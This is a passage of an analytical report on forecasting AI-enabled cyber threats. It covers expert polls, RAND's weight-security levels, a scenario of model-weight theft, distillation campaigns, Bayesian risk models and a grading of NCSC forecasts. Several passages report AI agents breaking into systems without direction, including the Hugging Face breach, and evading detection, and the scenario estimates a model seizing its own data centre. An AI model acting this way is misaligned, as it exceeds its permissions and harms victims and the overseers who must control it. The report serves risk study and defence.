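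Specialists and managers also learn about threats from different places. A specialist at an AI developer may see unpublished test results months before anyone else. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. A manager sees the organisation's own incidents and security vendors' reports, including their yearly predictions. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which reviews 27 estimates, notes that commercial incentives may have inflated many of the vendors' headline numbers, so vendors' figures need to be used with care.

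None of these surveys asked both groups to rank the same threats for the same two organisations, such as a supermarket chain and a frontier AI developer. Doing so could separate the two explanations. If the groups mainly face different threats, their rankings for each organisation should agree. If they mainly see different evidence, the specialists should rank attacks on AI and attacks by agents higher than the managers do, even for the supermarket.

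Until someone does, the managers' answers are a reasonable guide to which attacks will cause the most incidents over the next year or so, and the specialists' answers should get more weight on rare attacks with very large losses. Both groups worry about agents and AI applications with access to valuable systems. Gartner puts the compromise of AI applications in its critical group, and the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rank rules for agents' access third.

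### Panels that estimated probabilities

Some expert groups predict only whether risk will rise or fall. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) describes a US National Academies consultation, which concluded that AI will raise cyber risk in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run with enough investment. Other panels have estimated probabilities, which are easier to compare.

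In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and could revise their own. On average, they gave a 21% probability that cyberattacks and weapons made or used with AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took additional measures, and 12% with pragmatic measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

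The category covers biological and other weapons as well as hacking, so the 21% can't be read as a forecast about cyberattacks. The closest category to attacks by agents was AI that pursues its own goals, with estimates of about 17% without additional measures and 9% with them. Attacks on AI systems were a separate category, which was not among the five most severe risks. Gekker and colleagues' importance column suggests nearly the reverse ranking of these classes, perhaps because Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to the whole world, while the workshop looked for projects that would advance AI security.

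The experts' estimates are probably too high. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. They also acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated only risks in their own field.

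For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that the event would happen before 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all, which would make the experts' overall probability by then about 16%. That figure covers every cause involving AI and events with as few as 50 deaths, so it is hard to reconcile with 21% for a single category that requires a far larger death toll. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

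The same panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were about $21 billion in 2025. These forecasts will be easy to check, unlike most survey answers.

| Year | Median expert forecast, slow AI progress | Median expert forecast, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

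The experts expect losses to more than double by 2031 even if AI improves slowly, and to be about half as high again if it improves rapidly. Many of them named deception through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages as a main driver. Even the median forecast for rapid progress is cautious, because it falls well below the recent trend. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and two more doublings by 2031 would bring them to about $84 billion. The experts gave a one-in-four chance, though, that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

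The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters whether an AI-enabled attack attributed to a state would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The criteria were fairly broad, since AI-written phishing messages counted as substantial use of AI and a two-hour outage counted as disruption. The group's final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

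This is only slight evidence that the panel was well informed. The 4% dates from the end of the period, when forecasters knew that almost all of it had passed without a qualifying attack. A forecaster who had said 30% at the start would also have been on the right side, since 30% still makes "no" the more likely outcome. The question also excluded attacks by criminals, and a "yes" required someone to notice that AI was used, identify the state responsible and say so publicly, all within about six months.

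The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. If the same holds for AI security, specialists' probabilities are no more reliable than those of good generalists. Specialists may have more of an advantage in identifying threats that generalists would miss.

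## Scenarios of model theft and numerical risk models

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' survey rated deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project. Forecasters can't extrapolate from past thefts, however, because there is no confirmed case of a state taking a frontier model's weights. They can instead write a scenario, a dated story in which each event leads to the next. They can also build a numerical risk model, which splits the threat into steps, estimates each one and calculates a total. Both methods make a forecast's assumptions explicit, so critics can check each one separately.

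### RAND's five security levels

A forecast of weight theft has to specify how well the developer protects the weights and how capable the attacker is. RAND (2024) developed a scale for both after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, but not a foreign intelligence service. The budgets and team sizes in the table come from a summary of RAND's classes by Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*.

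| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000, several days | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | $10,000, several weeks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | $1 million, several months, about 10 people | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
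| SL4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations | $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of them are probably out of reach for the three least capable classes of attacker but feasible for states. A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because an attacker needs only one way in. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries them all has a 23% chance of success (1 − 0.95^5).

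In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A forecast that a company will reach SL5 by a certain date therefore relies on a standard that experts dispute.

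The size of frontier models helps defenders. Dean assumes that the weights take up about 8 terabytes in December 2026. To copy them in two months, a thief would have to send out about 1.5 megabytes a second without interruption. Many home internet connections can handle that rate, but it could stand out on a connection with a strict limit. If the developer capped all outgoing data at a tenth of that rate, the copying would take at least 20 months. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps very useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

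### From faster research to theft

Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading American developer, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival.

In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research. A model that doubles the speed of research is especially valuable to a rival because it helps build its successors, and the research secrets behind it become more valuable too. China therefore steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security. Both countries also attack each other's AI projects, so China moves its researchers to an isolated site.

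| Date | Speed-up of AI research | Level for weights | Level for research secrets | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 times | 2 | 2 | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 2 times | 3 | 2 | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 5 times | 3 | 3 | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 4 | 3 | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,000 times | 5 | 5 | 200,000 hours |

These figures are for OpenBrain. The hacking horizon is the length of task that its best internal model completes half the time, at no more than human cost. Task length is the time a top team of five would need. Dean's security levels are also stricter than RAND's. To be at a given level for weights, a developer must have a 95% chance of stopping the class of attacker matched to that level from stealing them within two months. Even then, if a persistent attacker ran ten such operations, each with an independent 5% chance of success,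 at least one would succeed about 40% of the time.

The forecast for 2026 assumes much slower growth than the forecast for 2027. To go from 50 minutes to 5 hours in a year, the horizon must double every 4.6 months, almost the same as the 4.7 months that AISI later measured on its own tasks. To go from 5 hours to 200,000 hours in the following year, it must double every 24 days. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would be about 29 hours in December 2027.

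Dean gets the faster growth by assuming that hacking ability rises as AI research speeds up. The assumption is plausible if AI does automate research, since hacking ability could improve along with everything else. But the forecasts for hacking, theft and security in 2027 then all depend on one disputed premise, and if it is wrong, they could all be wrong.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are small and many people know them. Dean compares leaking secrets at 1 kilobyte a month with leaking weights at 2 terabytes a month, and says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth. Those figures give a factor of two billion, which strengthens the argument. Limiting outgoing data also does not stop an employee who can remember the idea.

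Dean therefore tracks how many people know the secrets. In December 2026, about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to important secrets, and 20 of them are spies or under coercion. A year later, only 100 people have access and none is compromised.

### What the polls support

Dean drew partly on two polls of participants in AI security sessions run by FAR.Labs. In the first, at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

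The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not the probability of theft. A respondent could have agreed whether they thought the probability was 55% or 95%. People who attend an AI security workshop are also likely to be more worried about theft than other security professionals.

The statement implies a rough minimum risk. "Most likely" means a probability above 50%, or at least about 13% a year if the risk is the same every year until the end of 2029. At 13% a year, there would be a 76% chance of no theft by December 2026, so the lack of a confirmed case so far is only slight evidence against the respondents' view. It is even weaker evidence because thefts can stay secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

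Most respondents at the same workshop were pessimistic about defence. Of the 27, 17 agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government also helped. Fifteen disagreed that a government could get a whole development effort to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion for the task.

The second poll, held online in January 2025, had only about ten respondents, so one person could noticeably change the results. They estimated a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after vetting. If each researcher poses the same independent risk, that risk is about 0.36% per person, and the chance of at least one spy or coerced person would be about 30% in a group of 100 and nearly 100% in a group of 2,000.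 Limiting access would therefore reduce the risk a great deal but not eliminate it.

Respondents also estimated a 47% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft of frontier weights within a month. If the government discovered that China had stolen a very capable hacking model, they gave a 33% chance to an urgent intervention to reach SL5 within six months. Assuming the theft happens, multiplying the two gives only about 15%. Dean chose somewhat different values, with discovery within a month and about a year to reach SL5. A convincing scenario can still be improbable because each additional step lowers its overall probability.

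The respondents gave a 41.5% chance that the planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than respondents may have assumed. The forecast of SL5 by the end of 2027 is therefore conditional on the scenario.

### How the forecast compares with December 2026

A Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 gives the first public check on the security levels. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Dean forecast level 3 for that month, or 3.3 in a version with decimals,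 which was correct or slightly too optimistic.

In the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports, the companies don't dispute the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

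The match is weak evidence for Dean's theory, because the forecast began at level 2 in December 2024 and a forecaster with no theory could have guessed one level of improvement in two years. The jump from level 3 to level 5 in 2027 is a bolder prediction. ProtoThema notes that stricter access controls and handling of research data could slow a company's development while it competes with others, which gives developers a reason to delay the improvement Dean expects.

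AI may also be making a fixed set of protections less effective. RAND defines its attacker classes by budget and team size, and its experts judged what each class could do in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on AISI's Zero Energy range is less than an amateur's budget on RAND's scale. The test conditions favoured the model, so the result doesn't show that every amateur can now match an intelligence service. But a developer that meets the 2024 checklist for SL3 may no longer be able to stop a criminal group with $1 million and the best available model.

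Nobody has measured the hacking horizon as Dean defines it. The forecast level, five hours of work by a team of five, is 25 person-hours. The closest comparison is AISI's 32-step network, which would take one expert an estimated 20 hours. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs earlier in 2026. The models therefore seem to have reached roughly the forecast level, possibly some months early, though a single undefended network is weak evidence.

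Dean's forecast for China looks less accurate. Dean predicted that China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, but in September American security agencies were still describing six separate Chinese companies that copied American models. Early steps towards a merger could be secret, but there is little public sign of one.

Dean also estimated how likely OpenBrain's best model was to take control of part of its own data centre, so that people could regain control only by shutting the computers down. The estimate was 1% for December 2026 and 80% a year later. OpenAI was able to contain the agents that broke into its systems in the summer of 2026, so that case appears to fall short of this definition. The agents still got surprisingly far, given that respondents to the second FAR.Labs poll had thought a model would need a hacking horizon of most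 of a year to take over its own server. But the poll asked about a data centre at SL4, and OpenAI's protection was apparently weaker.

The forecast puts the theft of model weights in early 2027, and press accounts of the security assessments describe weaknesses rather than a theft. It has done well so far where it extended existing trends by a year or two, but its most distinctive claims are all about 2027.

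### Whether weights are still worth stealing

China may not need to steal weights if it can get most of the benefit in easier ways. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, states that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it makes their development much faster and cheaper.

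The companies do this by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sending requests through resellers that hide where the requests come from, so they don't have to break into a data centre. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning. Developers can respond by limiting how much reasoning a suspicious customer sees or by quietly switching that customer to a weaker model.

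Open-weight models weaken the motive further. In AISI's tests, the best ones were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. If a theft takes two months, the thief gets the model only two to five months before an equally good one becomes free to download. That lead may not be worth a major operation and the risk of American retaliation. But the open models aren't perfect substitutes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot itself says its best model, Kimi K3, trails the top American ones, although it beats some of them at certain tasks.

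A few months could still be valuable if AI greatly speeds up research, as the rest of the scenario also assumes. At the five-fold speed-up that Dean forecasts for April 2027, five months of research would produce as much progress as 25 months without AI. At a 1.3-fold speed-up, five months would be equivalent to only six and a half, and the case for stealing the weights would be much weaker.

Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. A rival can't query a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, and it gets few examples of dangerous hacking from a public model that usually refuses to provide them. A thief with the weights gets all the model's abilities and can remove the refusals. Alternatives to theft, such as distillation and open models, therefore reduce the value of stealing a model already on sale much more than the value of stealing an unreleased one.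 If developers wait longer to release their best models, theft will become more attractive even while open models keep up with the public ones.

Research secrets may be a better target than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to obtain them. It notes that stolen weights give a rival one working model, while a stolen technique can improve every model the rival builds afterwards. It cites estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, or cut it to roughly a third in a year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of such techniques could therefore do about three times as much with the same chips.

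Secret techniques are useless to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. That rules out most criminals but not a state with a large AI industry. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers in every class, even amateurs, could feasibly obtain secrets through people, for instance from careless remarks at a conference or a party.

A stolen secret can be valuable even if the thief doesn't use it to build AI. ProtoThema reports that the US National Security Agency recently called undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a significant threat to encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. An intelligence service that has stored encrypted messages for years would have a strong motive to steal such a discovery. The discovery might fit in a few pages, so limits on copying terabytes of data wouldn't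 protect it.

Whether model theft is a leading threat also depends on what counts as theft. If distillation counts, as it does among RAND's 38 routes, foreign companies already take capabilities from American models on a very large scale. If only copying the weight files counts, no state is confirmed to have done it, and the threat's importance depends on what a state would do with an unreleased model. The evidence so far suggests that distillation and the theft of secrets are greater threats than weight theft, because both are easier and together they offer much of the benefit. Weight theft may still cause the largest single loss.

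### Splitting a threat into steps

A scenario describes one course of events, but a forecaster also needs to know how the total risk changes if one part turns out differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating this with Bayesian networks.

Jackson and colleagues start from AI developers' thresholds for extra precautions, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. Most of these describe an ability and don't estimate how much harm would follow. One exception, from the AI company Magic, gives some numbers. Its threshold includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold, but this doesn't account for how many experts would attack or whether defenders would find the same flaws first. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to account for such factors and express the result as a probability.

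A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study, and the following small, invented network shows how the method works. The first node is whether an attacker personalises a message with AI, which happens in 40% of cases. It influences the second node, whether the recipient enters a password, which happens for 10% of personalised messages and 4% of others. The last node is whether the attacker takes over the account, which happens in 30% of cases where the recipient enters a password, because the other accounts require a second proof of identity.

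The chance that the recipient enters a password is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 6.4%, and the chance of a takeover is 30% of that, or 1.9%. A forecaster can update one table without redoing the others. For example, if new evidence shows that attackers personalise 80% of messages, the chance of a takeover rises to 2.6%. If companies then extend their use of a second proof of identity so that only 10% of entered passwords lead to a takeover, the chance falls to 0.9%.

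The network can also be used to infer a likely cause from an outcome. Suppose an investigator knows that someone entered a password but not how the attacker wrote the message. In the original example, personalised messages account for 4 of the 6.4 percentage points, so there is a 62.5% chance that the attacker used AI. Investigators often have to make this kind of inference.

Researchers can estimate some of these numbers directly, using experiments to measure how often people fall for a message and surveys to measure how many accounts have extra protection. Jackson and colleagues want to use benchmarks and other tests of AI models in the same way. For example, a hacking score should affect the node for a technical step but shouldn't directly change the estimated number of criminals.

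Other numbers have to come from experts, and the way researchers ask for them matters. RAND asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, then showed them the draft scores and held workshops to discuss disagreements. The final scores were rough summaries of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked participants for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale. Neither kind of score can be used directly as a probability in a Bayesian network, because an attack that 60% of experts call feasible could still have a 5% or 95% chance of success.

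A network can be wrong even if every number in it is right, because its designer may have left out an arrow. In the phishing example, companies might add protection because attackers use more AI. Without an arrow for this reaction, the model would overstate the growth in losses. Comparing the model's predictions with actual losses might reveal the mistake.

### A worked estimate and its uncertainty

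To turn an attack's probability of success into an expected loss, a forecaster has to multiply it by the number of attackers, how often each one tries and what a success costs the victim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million a year.

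If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to 100 × 20 × 0.08 × $1 million = $160 million. More attempts alone would add $50 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $30 million. The remaining $30 million of the increase arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them would therefore understate the loss.

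The $160 million figure is less precise than it looks. Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that each of the four inputs is between half and twice its central value. If all four were at the low end, the loss would be $10 million, and if all were at the high end, it would be about $2.6 billion. Independent inputs would rarely all be extreme in the same direction, so analysts usually estimate the range with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

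| Uncertainty in the inputs | Range with a 90% chance of containing the loss |
|---|---|
| All four within a factor of 2, independent | $40 million to $640 million |
| All four within a factor of 2, rising and falling together | $10 million to $2.6 billion |
| Number of groups within a factor of 10, the others within a factor of 2, independent | $12 million to $2.1 billion |
| Number of groups within a factor of 10, the others known exactly | $16 million to $1.6 billion |

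The ranges rest on the assumption that high and low errors are equally likely in proportional terms, so twice the central value is as likely as half of it. The average loss in the first row is about $228 million, compared with a central estimate of $160 million, because high errors add more to the average than low errors subtract. A government that budgets for the central estimate would set aside too little on average.

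The second row may be the most realistic for AI. A better AI model could attract new groups, let each group make more attempts and raise the success rate, so the inputs would tend to be high together. Treating them as independent gives a range that is far too narrow.

The last two rows show which research would help most. If nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, measuring the other inputs perfectly hardly narrows the range of the estimate. Testers can measure success rates in laboratories much more easily than anyone can count criminal groups, so research money may go to success rates, which are already the best-known input.

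The uncertainty also makes thresholds harder to use. Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards once annual losses exceed $150 million. Given the uncertainty in the first row, the chance that losses exceed this threshold is only about 53%. A regulator that waits until it is 95% sure will often act too late, while acting at 20% will often mean imposing unnecessary safeguards. Jackson and colleagues' method can provide the probability, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

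The greatest uncertainty about weight theft is how much harm it would do. The first FAR.Labs poll implies a 13% chance of theft each year. If we invent a range of losses, from $1 billion for a theft that only saves a rival a few months to $100 billion for one that enables a major attack, the expected loss would be between $130 million and $13 billion a year. Even if better research doubled or halved the probability, the range would still span a factor of 100. Research on what a state could do with stolen weights before open models caught up would therefore improve the forecast more than another poll on whether a theft will happen.

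## Official and industry forecasts checked against events

The boldest predictions in *AI 2027* are about 2027 itself, so they can't be checked yet. The NCSC's record is the best available test of official forecasting in this field. The agency has published forecasts of AI's effect on cyber attacks since January 2024, and the periods covered by the first two have ended or soon will.

### The scale behind "likely"

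The NCSC expresses probability using a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. Each phrase stands for a numerical range of probabilities, so readers can score a judgement later. The examples below come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

| Phrase | Probability | Example from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
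| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant use in cyber operations |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Attackers get better at exploiting known flaws |

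"Realistic possibility" is the easiest phrase to misread, because in ordinary English it could describe a 10% chance. The gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring phrases distinct, but an analyst whose estimate falls in a gap, such as 52%, has to round it up or down to fit a range.

Editors often change the wording of a forecast's probability, which changes how likely readers think the event is. *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times in November 2026, correctly gives the NCSC's judgement on AI-powered ransomware as "highly likely" by 2028. But the headline uses "must expect" and the summary above the text uses "possible", so a reader could take the forecast to mean anything from near certainty to a small chance.

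Officials also use terms outside the probability scale when they speak. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Richard Horne's warning in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. "Real prospect" has no defined probability range, and the warning doesn't specify which count of incidents would rise. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled between the 2024 and 2025 reviews, so an unprecedented rise in that count would have to be even larger. Total reports have grown slowly, so a much smaller increase in them might qualify as unprecedented.

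### How the assessments changed

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years. The May 2025 assessment runs to 2027, and the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, issued in November 2026 alongside its annual review, runs to 2028. The last column of the table gives the judgements in that review and in Horne's public statements during the year.

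| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques | The threat to 2025 comes from better versions of them | Better versions will highly likely increase the volume and impact of attacks, without new kinds of attack | AI's main effect will be to speed up and scale existing techniques |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | AI is likely to help, but attackers still need human expertise | Highly likely the most significant development | Attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
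| Automation | More advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | A ransomware attack with AI-powered malware will highly likely hit critical infrastructure by 2028 |
| Attacks on AI | Outside the assessment's scope | Attackers will almost certainly exploit AI systems | Organisations must secure AI systems from design to maintenance |

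Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reported the 2026 judgement on old technology in June.

The first row has hardly changed in almost three years, while the second, on finding flaws, has changed most. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to make existing methods of finding flaws somewhat more efficient, mainly for attackers who were already capable. Fifteen months later it put this use of AI at the top of its list. By November 2026, according to techUK, the agency thought that finding and manually patching every flaw could not keep pace with discovery at machine speed.

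The agency's view of automation changed most after the annual review, when Haigh called it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some company networks unaided. In May 2025, the agency had given fully automated advanced attacks a 25–35% chance. The two statements describe different events, since a model can have an ability that no attacker uses, but they show how far the agency's view of the technology moved in 19 months.

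The NCSC's first assessment explicitly excluded threats to AI tools, so the agency cannot be credited or faulted for what it expected of prompt injection in 2024. The second lists direct and indirect prompt injection among techniques that already worked. Neither discusses agents that attack without instructions. The closest the agency came was a correct warning in 2025 that technical surprise was likely, but it did not indicate where the surprise might come from.

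The first assessment also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society. Such an assumption weakens a forecast unless the forecaster defines "significant breakthrough", because almost any forecasting error could otherwise be attributed to one. The 2025 assessment doesn't repeat the assumption.

### Grading the January 2024 assessment

The first assessment rated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over two years. Its four ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

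| Activity | Most capable states | Other capable states, hacking companies and organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
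| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast in the phishing row fits later reports of personalised messages written with language models. Its direction was fairly easy to predict, since the NCSC noted that AI could already write convincing lures without the usual spelling mistakes.

The NCSC's ratings for moving through a network went out of date fastest. They were reasonable in 2024, when models made almost no progress on AISI's simulated network. But in 2025, before the two-year forecast period ended, Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002's campaign, according to Anthropic. The NCSC's ratings covered only those two years, but organisations often plan their defences for longer.

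The judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 seems to have been right, because the first expert-level success in AISI's tests and Anthropic's first reports of large campaigns run with its coding agent came in 2025. This conclusion is provisional because a secret state programme could have been ahead of the public record.

The assessment also proposed judging whether attackers had succeeded in using AI by looking for increases in the volume, complexity and impact of their operations. This doesn't work, because too many other things affect the number of incidents for it to show how much AI contributes. Britain's count of nationally significant incidents fell in the latest figures, but attackers surely didn't get worse at using AI between 2025 and 2026.

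### Grading the May 2025 assessment

The second assessment contains more judgements that later events can test.

| Judgement | Stated probability | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases attacks on unpatched systems | 95% or more | The NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks using known flaws since September | Borne out |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws faster than within "days" | 95% or more | Attempts on the PHP flaws began within 45 minutes of the fixes | Borne out for prominent flaws |
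| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and a large vulnerable group | 95% or more | 13 large firms got early access to Mythos Preview, while 73% of PHP installations lack active support | Borne out, though a divide already existed |
| Attackers exploit AI systems as a way into other systems | 95% or more | Thieves used a chatbot's tokens to enter Salesforce databases | Borne out, mostly through stolen keys |
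| Skilled attackers automate evasion and work at larger scale | 80–90% | The agents in STAC6994 tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection | Borne out |
| Criminals focus on turning AI models and penetration-testing tools into hacking services | 80–90% | Attackers adopted ARTEX within about a month of its release | Largely borne out |
| AI improves zero-day discovery for attackers able to adapt or build models | 80–90% | Researchers found the PHP flaws with commercial models, and nobody knows how attackers learned of them | Unclear |

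The NCSC's forecast about penetration-testing tools is the most impressive, because it is specific and the agency made it over a year before ARTEX existed. The agency got one detail wrong, in that it expected criminals to concentrate on bypassing the safeguards of available models, but ARTEX users mostly chose models with no visible safeguards.

The zero-day forecast seems too narrow. The NCSC tied better discovery to attackers who could adapt a model or build their own, but a skilled researcher could find the PHP flaws with ordinary commercial models. The agency overestimated how long a shortage of data and expertise would hold attackers back, and the same mistake quickly made its 2024 ratings outdated.

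Several of the correct forecasts took little foresight, because they expected more of what the assessment itself describes attackers as already doing, which was using AI to research victims and find flaws. The NCSC also provides some of the evidence used to judge its forecasts. It draws on classified intelligence, which may make the forecasts better but makes them harder for outsiders to audit.

### Has a fully automated advanced attack happened?

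In its May 2025 assessment, the agency called "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved. It didn't define such an attack. A reasonable definition would require that no person makes decisions after setting the goal, that the AI carries out every stage from entry to result, that the attack takes more than stolen passwords or a published exploit, and that the victim is real and hasn't consented.

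| Case | No human decisions | Every stage | Advanced | Real victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign, 2025 | No | Mostly | Disputed | Yes |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No, the attackers had stolen credentials | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's Zero Energy range, December 2026 | Yes | No, a configuration error let the models reach internal systems | Yes | No |

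The breach of Hugging Face meets all four conditions, because OpenAI's agents picked the victim and broke in without anyone directing them. The main argument against counting it is that the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, and neither was involved. On that narrower reading, there is still no well-documented case.

The "development" of such attacks could also be read more broadly, to mean that somebody has built the ability to carry them out, whether or not anyone has used it against a victim. On that reading, GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy come close to fulfilling the forecast.

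The NCSC's reasoning has held up less well than its forecast. At Hugging Face, agents got in without a skilled attacker in the loop. Criminals and spies may still prefer to keep people involved, for example to avoid detection or to choose what to steal, but that preference could change quickly. The forecast period may also not be over, if "to 2027" includes that year.

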